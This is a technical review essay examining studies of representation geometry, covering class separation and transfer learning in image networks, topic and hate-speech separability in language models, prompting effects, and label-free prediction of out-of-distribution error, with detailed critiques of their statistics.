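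Networks with looser clusters, as measured by a higher dimension, tended to transfer better. This is despite the fact that, in GLUE's formula, a lower dimension makes the trained classes easier to separate. Chou and colleagues suggest that low dimension and low utility show that a network relies on a few features, perhaps shortcuts such as the grass behind a cow, but they did not test this by adding or removing shortcuts. Higher dimension goes with better transfer only among networks that have learned their task about equally well, since an untrained network has a very high dimension and transfers badly.

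### Choosing between two sets of weights

Chou and colleagues next tried the rule on public ImageNet networks, using 20 architectures from the PyTorch library that each have an older and a newer set of weights. The newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. When one set had both higher dimension and higher utility, each by more than the combined standard errors, they predicted it would transfer better. Otherwise they made no prediction. They then compared transfer accuracy on nine collections, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

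They report that choosing by the geometry identified the better set of weights in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%), while choosing by ImageNet accuracy was right in 37%. The text says the comparisons cover 15 architectures and nine collections, which would make 135. The results table lists 14 architectures, which gives 126, and its scores add up to 92. Choosing by the geometry meant choosing the older weights for 13 of these architectures and the newer ones for the other, a Wide ResNet.

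The reported 37.22% uses a different denominator. It equals 67 out of 180, and 180 is the number of comparisons that 20 architectures and nine collections would give, including the pairs for which the geometry made no prediction. On the 126 comparisons, ImageNet accuracy picked the better set 40 times (32%), with one tie.

ImageNet accuracy is a weak baseline, though, because it always pointed to the newer weights, which were usually worse for transfer. Always choosing the older weights, without measuring anything, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%). The geometry was right in seven more, and this advantage comes entirely from the Wide ResNet, where it was right in eight of nine comparisons. Its success there counts in its favor, because this was the only listed pair of convolutional networks in which the newer weights were better, but one pair is little evidence.

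The comparisons also aren't independent. Eight of the 14 architectures belong to one family, RegNet, and each pair appears nine times. If a pair counts as correct when the prediction held for most collections, predicting from the geometry is right for 12 of the 14 pairs, and always choosing the older weights is right for 11. Counting wins also ignores their size. A lead of 0.2 points on skin lesions for one MobileNet counts as much as a lead of 17 points on aircraft for one RegNet (40.4% against 23.0%).

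The result does not depend on GLUE either. Chou and colleagues repeated the test with NC1, numerical rank, the participation ratio and the average distance within classes, alone and in pairs. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 76%, and some of these alternatives did slightly better than dimension and utility.

The table does show that a higher ImageNet score can accompany a large loss in transfer accuracy. For one of the smaller RegNets, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 79.7% but lowered transfer accuracy on cars from 54.0% to 40.5%. Kornblith and colleagues' results offer a partial explanation, because the newer training recipes often include label smoothing, one of the losses that increased class separation and reduced transfer. The results for individual collections also fit this explanation. On cars, the older weights were better for 11 of the 14 architectures, but on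 pets, where many breeds are ImageNet labels, the newer weights were better for 11.

After full retraining on flowers or cars, the two sets of weights were about equally accurate, although the older set sometimes learned faster at first. This agrees with what Kornblith and colleagues found.

### The vision transformers

Most of the predictions failed for only two architectures, both vision transformers. The geometry favoured the older weights for all three transformers in the table, but these predictions were correct in only 12 of 27 comparisons, compared with 80 of 99 for the convolutional networks. They were correct in seven of the nine comparisons for the smallest transformer (ViT-B/16), four for the middle one (ViT-L/16) and one for the largest (ViT-H/14).

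The middle transformer's result is the hardest to explain. Its newer weights transferred better than the older ones, with accuracy rising from 84.2% to 87.2% on cars and from 45.5% to 55.8% on aircraft. They should have been much worse, because they had the largest drop of any pair in both dimension (from 9.56 to 6.49) and utility.

However, the transformer pairs test something different from the convolutional pairs, which compare two ways of training on ImageNet. Both networks in a transformer pair had first learned from another collection. Chou and colleagues labelled as "older" the network with only a final linear classifier fitted to ImageNet, and as "newer" the one whose weights were all retrained on ImageNet. Comparing them tests whether further training on ImageNet helps a network that has already learned a great deal from other data. Size may matter too, since the rule did worse on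 the larger transformers, but three networks are too few to separate these explanations.

ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, the two networks that Ponde and colleagues studied, were among the 20 architectures but are not in the table of predictions. Both have two public sets of weights, so repeating the rangoli test on each set would show how much its outcome depends on the training recipe.

### Corrupted images

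The pattern changes if the categories stay the same. Chou and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10 images corrupted with added noise, fog, changed brightness or contrast, coarse pixels or heavy image compression. The labels were the same as in training, so the networks could classify the images without a new probe. Ordinary test accuracy was the best predictor of performance on the corrupted images, though it didn't always work, and the link between compressed clusters and poor performance did not hold.

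Kornblith and colleagues cite earlier studies that similarly found that ImageNet accuracy strongly predicts pretrained networks' accuracy on shifted images of the same classes. In their own comparison of losses, the connection was weaker, but the losses differed much less on shifted images than on new classes.

This makes sense if compression removes differences within a class. A clear photograph and a foggy photograph of the same cat should get the same vector, so a network can safely discard the difference between them. But discarding the difference between two car models that share a label makes them harder to separate later as new categories. A measure that predicts transfer to new categories may therefore be useless for predicting robustness to new conditions, and vice versa.

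### How far the two positions agree

Part of the disagreement arises because the papers make different comparisons. Galanti and colleagues' theorem concerns what happens as the number of training classes grows. It does not address whether, of two networks trained on the same classes, the one with tighter clusters will do better on new ones. Kornblith and colleagues made that comparison with 1,000 classes and Chou and colleagues with ten, and in both cases tighter clusters usually went with worse transfer. Transfer seems to benefit from having many training classes rather than from tight clusters, perhaps because a network needs more varied features to distinguish a thousand classes than to distinguish five.

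How closely the new task is related to the training classes explains another part of the variation in results. Tight clusters helped when the new task reused training classes, as with pets, and hurt most when it divided a training class into finer ones, as with cars. The theorem covers an intermediate case, where the classes are new but come from the same pool as the training classes.

Tighter clusters don't reliably help, even when the new classes come from the same collection as the training classes. Galanti and colleagues cite work by Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in which training that encouraged tighter clusters improved few-shot learning on such classes. Kornblith and colleagues cite the same work alongside a study by Liu and colleagues, in which a change to the loss lowered class separation and raised few-shot accuracy.

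The number of examples of each new class may also matter. In terms of the few-shot theory, compression could strengthen the signal between the new classes but lower their dimension, so the net effect would depend on which changes more. The training CDNV and training dimension do not measure this directly, because they describe the training classes, not the new ones.

Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by holding out 100 ImageNet classes at random and training one architecture on the other 900 at several temperatures, so that only the degree of compression varies. They could then measure transfer accuracy on the 100 held-out classes and on collections such as cars and aircraft, first with five examples per class and then with several hundred. If higher temperatures reduced accuracy only on cars and aircraft, the relation between the old and new classes would explain most of the conflict.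 If they also reduced it on the held-out classes, tight clusters would hurt transfer even in the situation the theorem describes.

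## Testing language models on distinct, related and contested topics

Because language models have no fixed list of trained categories, Ponde and colleagues order their text experiments by how easily people can tell two topics apart. They expect separation to be strongest for computer science and Shakespeare, which readers can easily tell apart. They expect it to be weaker for information security and the theory of computation, which a specialist can distinguish, and weakest for hateful and non-hateful tweets, because people often disagree about which tweets are hateful.

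### Results for the three pairs

Each topic has 100 sentences, and each sentence's vector is the average of its token vectors in the final layer. The table gives the cosine separability ratio, the normalised covariance difference F, and F's p-value from 1,000 shuffles of the labels. Ponde and colleagues use PCA to reduce the vectors to 50 dimensions before computing the covariances. The first number in each cell is for GPT-OSS-20B and the second is for BERT-large.

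| Pair | Cosine ratio | F | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.406 / 1.487 | 1.238 / 1.267 | <0.001 / <0.001 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.358 / 1.505 | 1.268 / 1.195 | <0.001 / <0.001 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.012 / 1.012 | 0.416 / 0.492 | 0.025 / 0.130 |

Both models separate the academic topics far better than the tweets. The ratio for the tweets is barely above 1.010, the value that would arise even without any separation if Ponde and colleagues counted each tweet's zero distance from itself.

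The covariances add little evidence of a difference between the two kinds of tweet. The only sign of one is the p-value of 0.025 for GPT-OSS-20B, and with two independent tests there is about a 5% chance that at least one p-value will be that low even if there were no difference. The covariance term makes up 93–94% of the Gaussian KL divergence, which Ponde and colleagues take as confirmation that the centroids contribute almost nothing, but sampling noise alone could produce a share that high in 50 dimensions.

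A ratio this close to 1 means that hatefulness accounts for very little of the overall variation among the tweets, though they could still be classified accurately.

### The missing middle step

Ponde and colleagues conclude that separability broadly tracks how distinct the concepts are to people. If so, the related topics should be less separate than the distinct ones, but only two of the table's four comparisons show this, which is the number expected by chance. The ratio falls from 1.406 to 1.358 for GPT-OSS-20B but rises from 1.487 to 1.505 for BERT-large. F falls for BERT-large but rises for GPT-OSS-20B.

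The ratio may fail to show the expected order because it depends on the spread within each topic as well as the distance between topics. For squared distances, it equals 1 + D²/(v₁ + v₂), where D is the distance between the centroids and v₁ and v₂ are the variances within the two topics. Narrow topics have small variances, which raise the ratio. Shakespeare's lines cover many subjects and moods, whereas two of the three sentences that Ponde and colleagues print for the theory of computation are about finite automata. If v₁ + v₂ were 23% smaller for the related pair, D² could be 20% smaller and that pair would still have the higher ratio in BERT-large. Comparing the distances between centroids directly would show whether this happened.

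F has a different problem because it is already close to its maximum. If two covariance matrices are equally large, F can't exceed √2 (about 1.41), which it reaches when the two concepts vary in completely different directions. The values for both academic pairs are between 1.195 and 1.268, which leaves little room for one pair to be clearly more distinct than the other. The p-values can't rank the pairs either, because they are all the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can produce.

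The covariance part's share also rises from the first pair to the second, from 43% to 44% in GPT-OSS-20B and from 40% to 47% in BERT-large. Ponde and colleagues infer that the distinction depends more on the shape of the clouds as their centroids move closer together. However, the sampling noise in the covariance part doesn't shrink as the centroids move closer, so the covariance part's share would rise even if the shapes became no more informative.

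These numbers have no margins of error. Repeatedly drawing 100 sentences from each topic with replacement, and recomputing the ratios each time, would show how much they vary. If the range for 1.406 overlaps heavily with the range for 1.358, even the one ratio that fell as predicted would be weak evidence for the prediction.

### Six sciences in eleven models

Saglam and colleagues provide a better test of related topics, because all their texts are scientific abstracts, which share a similar style and structure. They compared computer science, electrical engineering, mathematics, physics, biology and statistics in 11 left-to-right language models, with 14,560 to 20,000 abstracts per field. They represented each abstract by its last token's vector. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they tried to fit a linear classifier that sorted every abstract correctly, and counted the pair as separable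 only if they succeeded.

The table shows the results at each model's best layer for eight of the models.

| Model | Numbers per vector | Separable pairs | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3 (24B) | 5,120 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4,096 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 3,584 | 14 of 15 | 99.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 2,304 | 13 of 15 | 99.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 8 of 15 | 98.7% |
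| GPT-2 Large | 1,280 | 5 of 15 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1,024 | 0 of 15 | 97.5% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 0 of 15 | 96.7% |

The first topics that become hard to separate are ones that people would also consider closely related. Computer science and electrical engineering are inseparable in nine of the 11 models. In the smaller models, computer science also overlaps with statistics, and physics overlaps with mathematics. These results support the idea that related topics lie closer together, and they are based on far more text than Ponde and colleagues used.

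The count of separable pairs exaggerates the differences between models. GPT-2 Medium separates no pair perfectly but sorts 97.5% of abstracts correctly, because one odd abstract among tens of thousands can make a pair inseparable. The count also follows the number of dimensions in a model's vectors almost exactly. Saglam and colleagues suggest that larger spaces capture complex meaning better, but a boundary in a larger space can also be adjusted in more ways to fit unusual abstracts. Projecting every model's vectors onto the same number of random directions would help distinguish these explanations.

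Saglam and colleagues describe no held-out abstracts for this test, so the accuracies may be somewhat too high. But the number of dimensions alone is unlikely to explain the perfect scores. A flat boundary can usually separate randomly labelled points only if there are fewer than about two per dimension, and every pair of fields has more than six abstracts per dimension (over 31,000 abstracts in at most 5,120 dimensions).

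They also removed every abstract filed under more than one of the main fields. That makes sense for a study of clear topics, but it removes borderline cases, such as an abstract on machine learning for signal processing filed under both computer science and electrical engineering. Such abstracts are the closest thing in science to contested examples. The hateful tweets were not filtered in this way.

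### Topic and disagreement change together

Taking both sets of tweets from one corpus is a sound way to study hateful tweets, but it confounds Ponde and colleagues' comparison of the tweets with the academic pairs. The tweets are more contested than the academic topics, but the two sets also share a subject, a platform and much of their vocabulary, while the two topics in each academic pair differ in subject.

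Ponde and colleagues also compared all six sets of texts using histograms of each neuron's activations. In both models, hateful and non-hateful tweets had the lowest KL divergence of any pair, including the two related areas of computer science. But these are the only two sets made up of tweets, so we would expect them to be the most similar whatever the models represent about hate. The same comparison could test relational order more fairly by checking whether information security and the theory of computation are both closer to general computer science than to Shakespeare.

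Vocabulary probably strongly affects averages of token vectors. *Emergence of Separable Manifolds in Deep Language Representations* (Mamou, Le and colleagues, 2020) measured how easily linear boundaries could separate 80 common words in BERT, using 50 occurrences of each. When the model could see the word, the vector mostly reflected which word it was. Words were easiest to separate at the input and became harder to separate in deeper layers, as context changed their vectors. Grammatical categories such as parts of speech also became harder to separate, but the change was smaller.

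All the words in the sentences of Ponde and colleagues' sets are visible, so a sentence about encryption and one about automata start with different input vectors, while two tweets about voting for Biden start with similar ones. Measuring the ratio on the average of these vectors, before the first layer, would show how much separation comes from vocabulary alone. If the academic pairs already have a ratio of 1.4 there, little of that separation can be attributed to the later layers.

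Averaging over tokens also dilutes insults, because a rude nickname may take up only two or three tokens in a tweet of 30. The representations of other tokens can carry some of its meaning, but in GPT-OSS-20B this is true only of tokens that come after it.

### What the annotators agreed on

The tweets come from *Hate Towards the Political Opponent* (Grimminger and Klinger, 2021), which collected 382,210 tweets from the weeks around the 2020 US election and selected 3,000 for annotation. Annotators labelled whether each tweet was hateful or offensive. They also labelled its stance on each candidate as in favour, against, mixed or neutral, or recorded that it did not mention the candidate.

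Grimminger and Klinger measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two people agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare, because two people who each call 11.7% of tweets hateful at random will agree on 79% of all the tweets. The annotators worked through four rounds of 100 tweets.

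| Round | Hateful or offensive | Stance on Trump | Stance on Biden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.02 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

In the first round, the two annotators agreed on hatefulness no better than chance, although they already agreed well on stance. They then discussed the tweets they disagreed on and added rules and examples to the guidelines. By the third round, their kappa for hatefulness was 0.73. In the fourth, one of them worked with a new annotator who had only the written guidelines, and kappa was 0.62, about the same as for stance on Trump. These values are rough because each round had only 100 tweets, of which perhaps a dozen were hateful.

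Hatefulness was therefore highly contested when the annotators relied on their own judgement, but much less so once they had detailed rules. One annotator, who had taken part in all four rounds, then labelled the whole corpus, so the final labels reflect only her reading of the rules.

The rules also define hate speech unusually broadly. Grimminger and Klinger cite a common definition of it as communication that disparages people for characteristics such as race, gender or religion, but their own label also covers name-calling aimed at politicians, such as "Dementia Joe" and "DonTheCon". None of the three hateful examples that Ponde and colleagues print, one of which is "Worship of dictator trump", attacks anyone for their race, gender, religion or a similar characteristic. The experiment is about rude political tweets, which may be harder or easier to separate than hate speech in the narrower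 sense.

Other corpora use different definitions of hate. Grimminger and Klinger trained BERT classifiers on three corpora and tested each on the others. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of flagged tweets that are hateful with the share of hateful tweets that the classifier flags, and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On the election tweets, a classifier trained on the same corpus scored 0.53, while those trained on the other two scored 0.14 and 0.29. Some of that gap comes from differences in subject matter and in how common hateful posts are, but the corpora evidently don't all label the same thing. A model could represent one definition of hate coherently and still appear not to when tested against another.

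### Could disagreement explain the result?

Mislabelled tweets move the two centroids closer together. We can easily estimate by how much if we assume that one of the two annotators in the fourth round labelled the corpus and the other was always right.

1. If both call 11.7% of tweets hateful and their kappa is 0.62, about 34% of the tweets in the hateful set don't belong there. About 4% of those in the non-hateful set don't belong there either.
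2. Misplaced tweets move each centroid towards the other. The gap shrinks to 1 − 0.34 − 0.04, or 0.62 of its true size, which is the same as kappa.
3. The squared gap falls to 0.62², or 0.38 of its true value. The misplaced tweets also slightly increase the variance within each set.
4. If correctly labelled sets had a ratio of 1.358, as the related academic topics do in GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio with these errors would be about 1.13.

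The ratio would fall to 1.012 only if kappa were about 0.2. This calculation treats cosine distances as squared distances between rescaled vectors and assumes that misplaced tweets are typical of the set they belong in. Disputed tweets are more likely to be borderline cases, which would lower the ratio less. Disagreement between annotators is therefore unlikely to explain the low ratio by itself.

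Ponde and colleagues suggest that the difficulty people have in labelling hate speech may have a counterpart in the geometry of language models. You could test this on a single topic by having several people label the same tweets, then checking whether the disputed tweets lie closer to the midpoint between the two centroids than the tweets on which everyone agrees. If the models separate disputed and undisputed tweets equally poorly, their difficulty has little to do with people's.

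### The missing control

The experiment most needs a comparison with an uncontested distinction within the same tweets. If that distinction also had a ratio close to 1, the low value for hatefulness would not be evidence about contested concepts in particular, whereas a ratio of 1.2 or 1.3 would make Ponde and colleagues' interpretation much stronger.

The corpus already labels 780 tweets as in favour of Trump and 1,236 as in favour of Biden, which could supply two sets of 100. Grimminger and Klinger's fine-tuned BERT classifier identified pro-Trump and pro-Biden tweets with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.91, compared with 0.53 for hateful tweets. Fine-tuning changes a model's vectors, so we can't infer the ratio in the original models from these scores.

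Hashtags make stance easier to detect. A tweet with the hashtag "#Trump2020" usually supports Trump, although the classifier mislabelled one that used the hashtag to criticise him. A fair control would remove hashtags from every tweet, including the hateful and non-hateful ones. It should also use only tweets on which two people agree about the stance, since agreement (kappa) on stance towards Trump was no higher than on hatefulness in the last round. Whether the writer claims to have voted already would be even less disputed, and two of the three non-hateful examples that Ponde and colleagues print make that claim.

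The opposite control would keep the contested label but give the two classes different topics. Hateful tweets about the election would probably separate clearly from non-hateful tweets about football, even though people would disagree just as much about which ones were hateful. This control would show directly how strongly the ratio depends on topic.

Using more tweets would also help. The corpus has 352 hateful tweets, so Ponde and colleagues could more than triple the size of their test without labelling anything new.

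### Hate speech in models trained to detect it

A small difference between two groups can be enough to classify them if the model has learned to make that difference consistent. In *HatePrototypes*, Proskurina, Carpentier and Velcin (2025) fine-tuned two small language models, BERT-base and OPT-125M, on four collections of hateful and ordinary posts. Two collections contain mostly explicit abuse, and the other two focus on implicit hate, which relies on sarcasm, coded language or stereotypes.

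They call these centroids prototypes, and they gave each new post the label of the prototype closest to it in direction. They scored the results with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. When they fine-tuned and tested BERT on the same collection, the prototypes scored between 74% and 82%, within one percentage point of the classifier BERT learned during fine-tuning.

In the four cases that Proskurina and colleagues examined, prototypes built from 50 examples of each kind did nearly as well as those built from 500. Ponde and colleagues' 100 tweets per set would therefore be enough to compute useful centroids in a model that separated the two kinds well.

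The differences in similarity were small even in these tuned models. Proskurina and colleagues tested a rule that stops at the first layer where a post's similarity to one class prototype exceeds its similarity to the other by some margin. OPT's accuracy levelled off at a margin of 0.05 on a collection of explicit abuse and 0.125 on a collection of implicit hate. They attribute the small margins to overlap between the two classes, whose posts mention the same groups of people and use many of the same expressions. So a measure of overall distance could suggest heavy overlap in a model that classifies most posts correctly.

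Prototypes also recovered information that a model's own classifier missed. After fine-tuning on one explicit collection, BERT's classifier scored only 43% on an implicit one. Prototypes made from labelled posts in the implicit collection scored 71% with the same vectors. BERT's representations distinguished many of the new posts, but the classifier's decision boundary was in the wrong place for them.

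However, these models had all learned from posts labelled for hate. BERT-base and OPT-125M are also much smaller than GPT-OSS-20B, and Proskurina and colleagues used one token's vector instead of an average. The results show that language models can learn the distinction, but they don't show that a general-purpose model already has it.

Proskurina and colleagues also tested two safety models, Llama Guard and a model based on BLOOMZ, without tuning them on the four collections. Both models are trained to detect unsafe content in general. Prototypes scored between 54% and 74% and beat the safety models' own decisions in all eight comparisons. These tests address the question more directly, but they are still only indirect evidence about GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large, because both safety models have learned categories that include hate or personal attacks.

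### A probe for the original models

Ponde and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of separation doesn't make classification impossible, and say that a classifier may have to learn a boundary that the representations don't already encode. A linear probe on the frozen vectors of GPT-OSS-20B and BERT-large would largely settle whether a usable linear boundary exists despite the low ratio, but they did not run one.

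On this corpus, Grimminger and Klinger's fine-tuned BERT-base classifier recognised 54% of hateful tweets and 94% of the others, so it would be right about 74% of the time on equal numbers of each. If a probe on a frozen model came close to 74%, most of what BERT-base could learn from the training tweets would already be available in the frozen model's vectors.

The second reference point is the accuracy the probe could reach without detecting hatefulness. About 31% of hateful tweets are against Biden, compared with 11% of non-hateful ones. A probe that only detected opposition to Biden would therefore be about 60% accurate on equal numbers of hateful and non-hateful tweets. So an accuracy of 62% would be weak evidence that the model represents hatefulness, even if it were clearly above 50%. Choosing hateful and non-hateful tweets with the same mix of stances would remove this shortcut.

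With all 352 hateful tweets and 352 others, a cross-validated accuracy of 65% would have a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, just small enough to distinguish it from 60%. The probe would also need to be tested on stance in the same tweets, because stance is uncontested and accuracy on it would make the accuracy on hatefulness easier to interpret.

### Adding a classification prompt

Ponde and colleagues also tested whether a model would separate the tweets better if told what to look for. They placed the same instruction before every tweet, asking the model to classify it as hate speech or not, and left the instruction's tokens out of the average. F fell from 0.416 to 0.389 in GPT-OSS-20B (p = 0.058) and from 0.492 to 0.483 in BERT-large (p = 0.165). With a similar prompt, F for computer science and Shakespeare fell from 1.238 to 1.157 in GPT-OSS-20B but stayed far above chance.

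They suggest that an identical prompt moves all the vectors towards a common region and reduces the differences between classes. On this account, computer science and Shakespeare start far enough apart to stay separate, but the prompt removes the little separation there was between the tweets.

The results don't show any special effect on hate speech, since F fell by 6.5% for both pairs in GPT-OSS-20B. The p-value rose from 0.025 to 0.058, crossing the conventional threshold of 0.05, but this change is far too small to establish that the prompt removed a real difference. Compression alone can't lower F. Moving every vector by the same amount leaves the covariances unchanged, and shrinking all the vectors equally changes the numerator and denominator of F in the same proportion. The prompt must have altered the directions in which the sentences vary, or their relative sizes.

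In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) measured how prompts change the separability of categories in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. In the main task, the models sorted sentences into joy, sadness, fear, anger and surprise. The researchers compared an instruction that listed the categories with prompts that contained 1 to 40 worked examples, and used manifold capacity to measure how easily a linear boundary could separate the categories.

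They read the vectors in two places. One was the average over the sentence's own tokens, the kind of vector Ponde and colleagues used. The other was the last token of the whole prompt, which came after the word "Category" and from which the model produces its answer. An instruction barely changed the average but clearly improved separability at the last token, from about layer 8 of Llama's 32 onwards. Ponde and colleagues therefore looked for the effect of an instruction where it tends to be weak.

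Worked examples did change the average, making the emotions easier to separate in the early and middle layers. They improved separation in the last token's vector even more than the instruction did. This suggests that a better version of the tweet test would put ten labelled tweets before each new one, end the prompt with a request for the label, and measure separation in both the average and the last token's vector at every layer.

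The results may not carry over directly. Kirsanov and colleagues used models that had not been trained to follow instructions, whereas GPT-OSS-20B has been. They generated their main set of sentences with another language model, though they repeated the main experiments on two public datasets of news articles and questions. BERT-large was trained only to fill in missing words and judge whether sentences belong together, so there is little reason to expect it to act on an instruction.

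A model's answers aren't a reliable substitute for measuring its vectors. When Kirsanov and colleagues gave Llama five worked examples, its accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples they chose, but the separability of the last token's vectors hardly changed. The model's final step often failed to use a distinction that was present in the layer before it.

Worked examples can improve separation even when their labels are wrong. Kirsanov and colleagues swapped the labels in some prompts, so that joyful sentences were labelled "anger", and the average vectors separated the emotions about as well as with the correct labels. Even examples for an unrelated task, such as identifying a sentence's topic, helped somewhat. If ten labelled tweets made hateful and non-hateful tweets easier to separate, the reason might be that the model represents election tweets in more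 detail after reading several. Repeating the test with the ten labels shuffled would show whether the annotators' definition of hate had made any difference.

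## Testing the same concept under new conditions

Much of the new material a deployed model processes will show familiar concepts under unfamiliar conditions. The new conditions don't change the right answer, so researchers can check whether a model makes more mistakes when its representations drift.

### Indian and Turkish roads

Ponde and colleagues built an activation blueprint from Indian street images and measured how far a set of Turkish images and a set of held-out Indian images diverged from it. The Turkish images had consistently higher KL divergence.

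They suggest using this comparison before deployment to check whether new examples of a class produce different representations from the examples a model learned from. But the experiment doesn't quite match that situation. ImageNet has no label for roads, so "road" is an unseen category for both networks, and neither learned it from Indian streets. Turkish streets could even be closer to ImageNet's photographs than Indian ones are. Without a road label, there is also no accuracy to compare with the divergence.

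The two sets come from different collections, and networks can often distinguish collections regardless of what the images show. A second collection of Indian road images would help separate the effect of country from the effect of collection. If those images diverged from the blueprint as much as the Turkish images do, country would explain little of the result.

The Turkish images may also be more varied. You could check by building a second blueprint from Turkish roads and comparing both countries' images with it. If each country's images were closer to their own blueprint, the two sets would differ in their typical activation pattern. If the Turkish images diverged more from both blueprints, greater variety would be the more likely explanation.

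### Sleeping and standing cats

The second test used a blueprint of sleeping cats. In both networks, the divergences of other sleeping cats and of standing cats were nearly identical. Ponde and colleagues suggest that ImageNet training does not require a network to separate cats by pose, whereas roads in two countries differ in several ways that may affect features the network has already learned.

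This is plausible, but the tests also differ in other ways. Ponde and colleagues picked all the cats by hand from one collection, so the source of the images stayed the same, and cats are a trained category while roads are not. Any of these differences could explain why only the roads drifted.

Equal divergences also don't show that the activation patterns are the same. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and a third of the sleeping cats produce each of the patterns (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), (0.25, 0.50, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25, 0.50). The blueprint gives each neuron a share of one third, and every sleeping cat has a divergence of 0.059 from it. If all the standing cats produce the second pattern, they also have a divergence of 0.059. The divergences would overlap completely, although the second neuron is the most active for every standing cat and for only a third of the sleeping ones. A linear probe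 for pose would detect this difference.

The networks gave a cat label to more than 75% of the cat images in Ponde and colleagues' main experiment. Counting the correct labels separately for each pose would have been easy and would have shown whether equal divergence goes with equal accuracy.

### Distance from familiar images

In *On the Importance of Feature Separability in Predicting Out-Of-Distribution Error*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tested whether the distance between new images and a reference set predicts a model's mistakes. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and gave it test images corrupted with effects such as blur, fog and noise. They then compared the activations for each corrupted set with those for the training images, using the Fréchet distance, which combines the differences between two sets' centroids and covariances.

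Xie and colleagues chose two corrupted sets to show that distance alone doesn't determine accuracy. The sets were almost equally far from the training images, at 223.4 and 224.0, but the network classified 61% of one correctly and only 47% of the other. Distance is still informative, because across all the corrupted sets a straight line relating it to the network's error accounted for 86% of the variation in error (R² = 0.86). The gap between the two sets is what you'd expect if the direction of a shift matters as well as its size, as it did when Avidan and colleagues rotated the variation within each class.

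### The dispersion score

Xie and colleagues propose measuring how well the shifted images separate from one another instead of how far they have moved. Their dispersion score needs no labels for the images:

1. Run the images through the network. Record each image's vector in the last hidden layer and the label that the network predicts.
2. Group the images by predicted label, and compute the centroid of each group.
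3. Compute the centre of all the images together.
4. Take the squared distance from each group's centroid to this centre, multiply it by the number of images in the group, and add up the results.
5. Divide by the number of classes minus 1, and take the logarithm.

As a formula,

score = ln [ Σ mⱼ ‖cⱼ − c‖² / (k − 1) ]

where mⱼ is the number of images in group j, cⱼ is the group's centroid, c is the overall centre, and k is the number of classes.

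In the made-up layer, four cats have their centroid at (0, 0), four dogs at (3, 0) and four cars at (10, 0). The overall centre is at (4.33, 0), and the squared distances from the centroids to it are 18.8, 1.8 and 32.1. The weighted sum is 210.7, so the score is ln(210.7/2), or 4.66. If fog moved every centroid halfway towards the centre without changing any predictions, each squared distance would fall to a quarter and the score would drop to 3.27.

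The score uses distances to the centre, but it also reflects the distances between groups, because the weighted sum equals the sum of mᵢmⱼ‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖² over all pairs of groups, divided by the total number of images. For the example, this is 16 × (9 + 49 + 100) / 12, which again gives 210.7.

Under this formula, doubling the number of images adds 0.69 to the score, so test sets need to be the same size. Doubling every activation adds 1.39, so you can't compare the scores of two networks without rescaling their activations. To turn a score into an estimate of accuracy, you have to fit a line to shifted sets whose labels you know, so the method avoids labels only for the set you want to assess.

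### How well the score tracks accuracy

Xie and colleagues tested three networks on images with 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, and later on collections with more natural shifts. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same objects, and Office-Home contains household objects in several styles. The table gives the average R² between each measure and the networks' error.

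| Measure | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion score | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Average confidence | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 0.77 |
| Fréchet distance | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| ProjNorm | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Rotation test | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Confidence is the probability a network assigns to the label it ranks highest. ProjNorm retrains the network on the shifted images and measures how much its weights change. This took about 30 times as long as computing the dispersion score. The rotation test measures how accurately a network predicts an image's orientation, and it requires a network trained for that extra task.

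Every measure in the table does quite well on the corrupted images, partly because this is an easy test. Heavier corruption lowers accuracy, so anything that changes steadily with severity will correlate with accuracy, even if it has nothing to do with separation. Natural shifts don't come in graded steps, and confidence, Fréchet distance and ProjNorm do much worse on them, while the dispersion score still does fairly well. The rotation test has almost the same R² as the dispersion score and ranks the test sets by error slightly better on both PACS and Office-Home.

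The score also worked with as few as 50 corrupted images. On test sets in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, its average R² was 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CIFAR-100.

Xie and colleagues also tested coherence, using a compactness score that measures how close images are to the centroid of their predicted group. For ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, this score was largely unrelated to error. Groups can stay tight while their centroids move closer together. If this holds more widely, a blueprint test that only tracks how scattered a concept has become could miss the change that causes errors.

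### When a network is confidently wrong

The dispersion score uses predicted labels, so it can be high even when many predictions are wrong. Suppose a shift moves half the cats in the made-up layer into the dog cluster and half the dogs into the cat cluster. The predicted groups are as tight and as far apart as before, so the score doesn't change, but the network now mislabels half the cats and dogs. If you grouped the images by their true labels, the cats' and dogs' centroids would coincide and the score would fall.

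Xie and colleagues found this problem with adversarial images, which contain small changes designed to cause mistakes. They fitted a line to results on corrupted images and used it to predict error on the adversarial ones. The dispersion score's predictions had an average squared error of 1.36, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 for the other measures they tested. Grouping the images by their true labels reduced it to 0.48. The adversarial changes had put images in the wrong groups and pushed the groups farther apart, whereas corruption usually brings them closer together.

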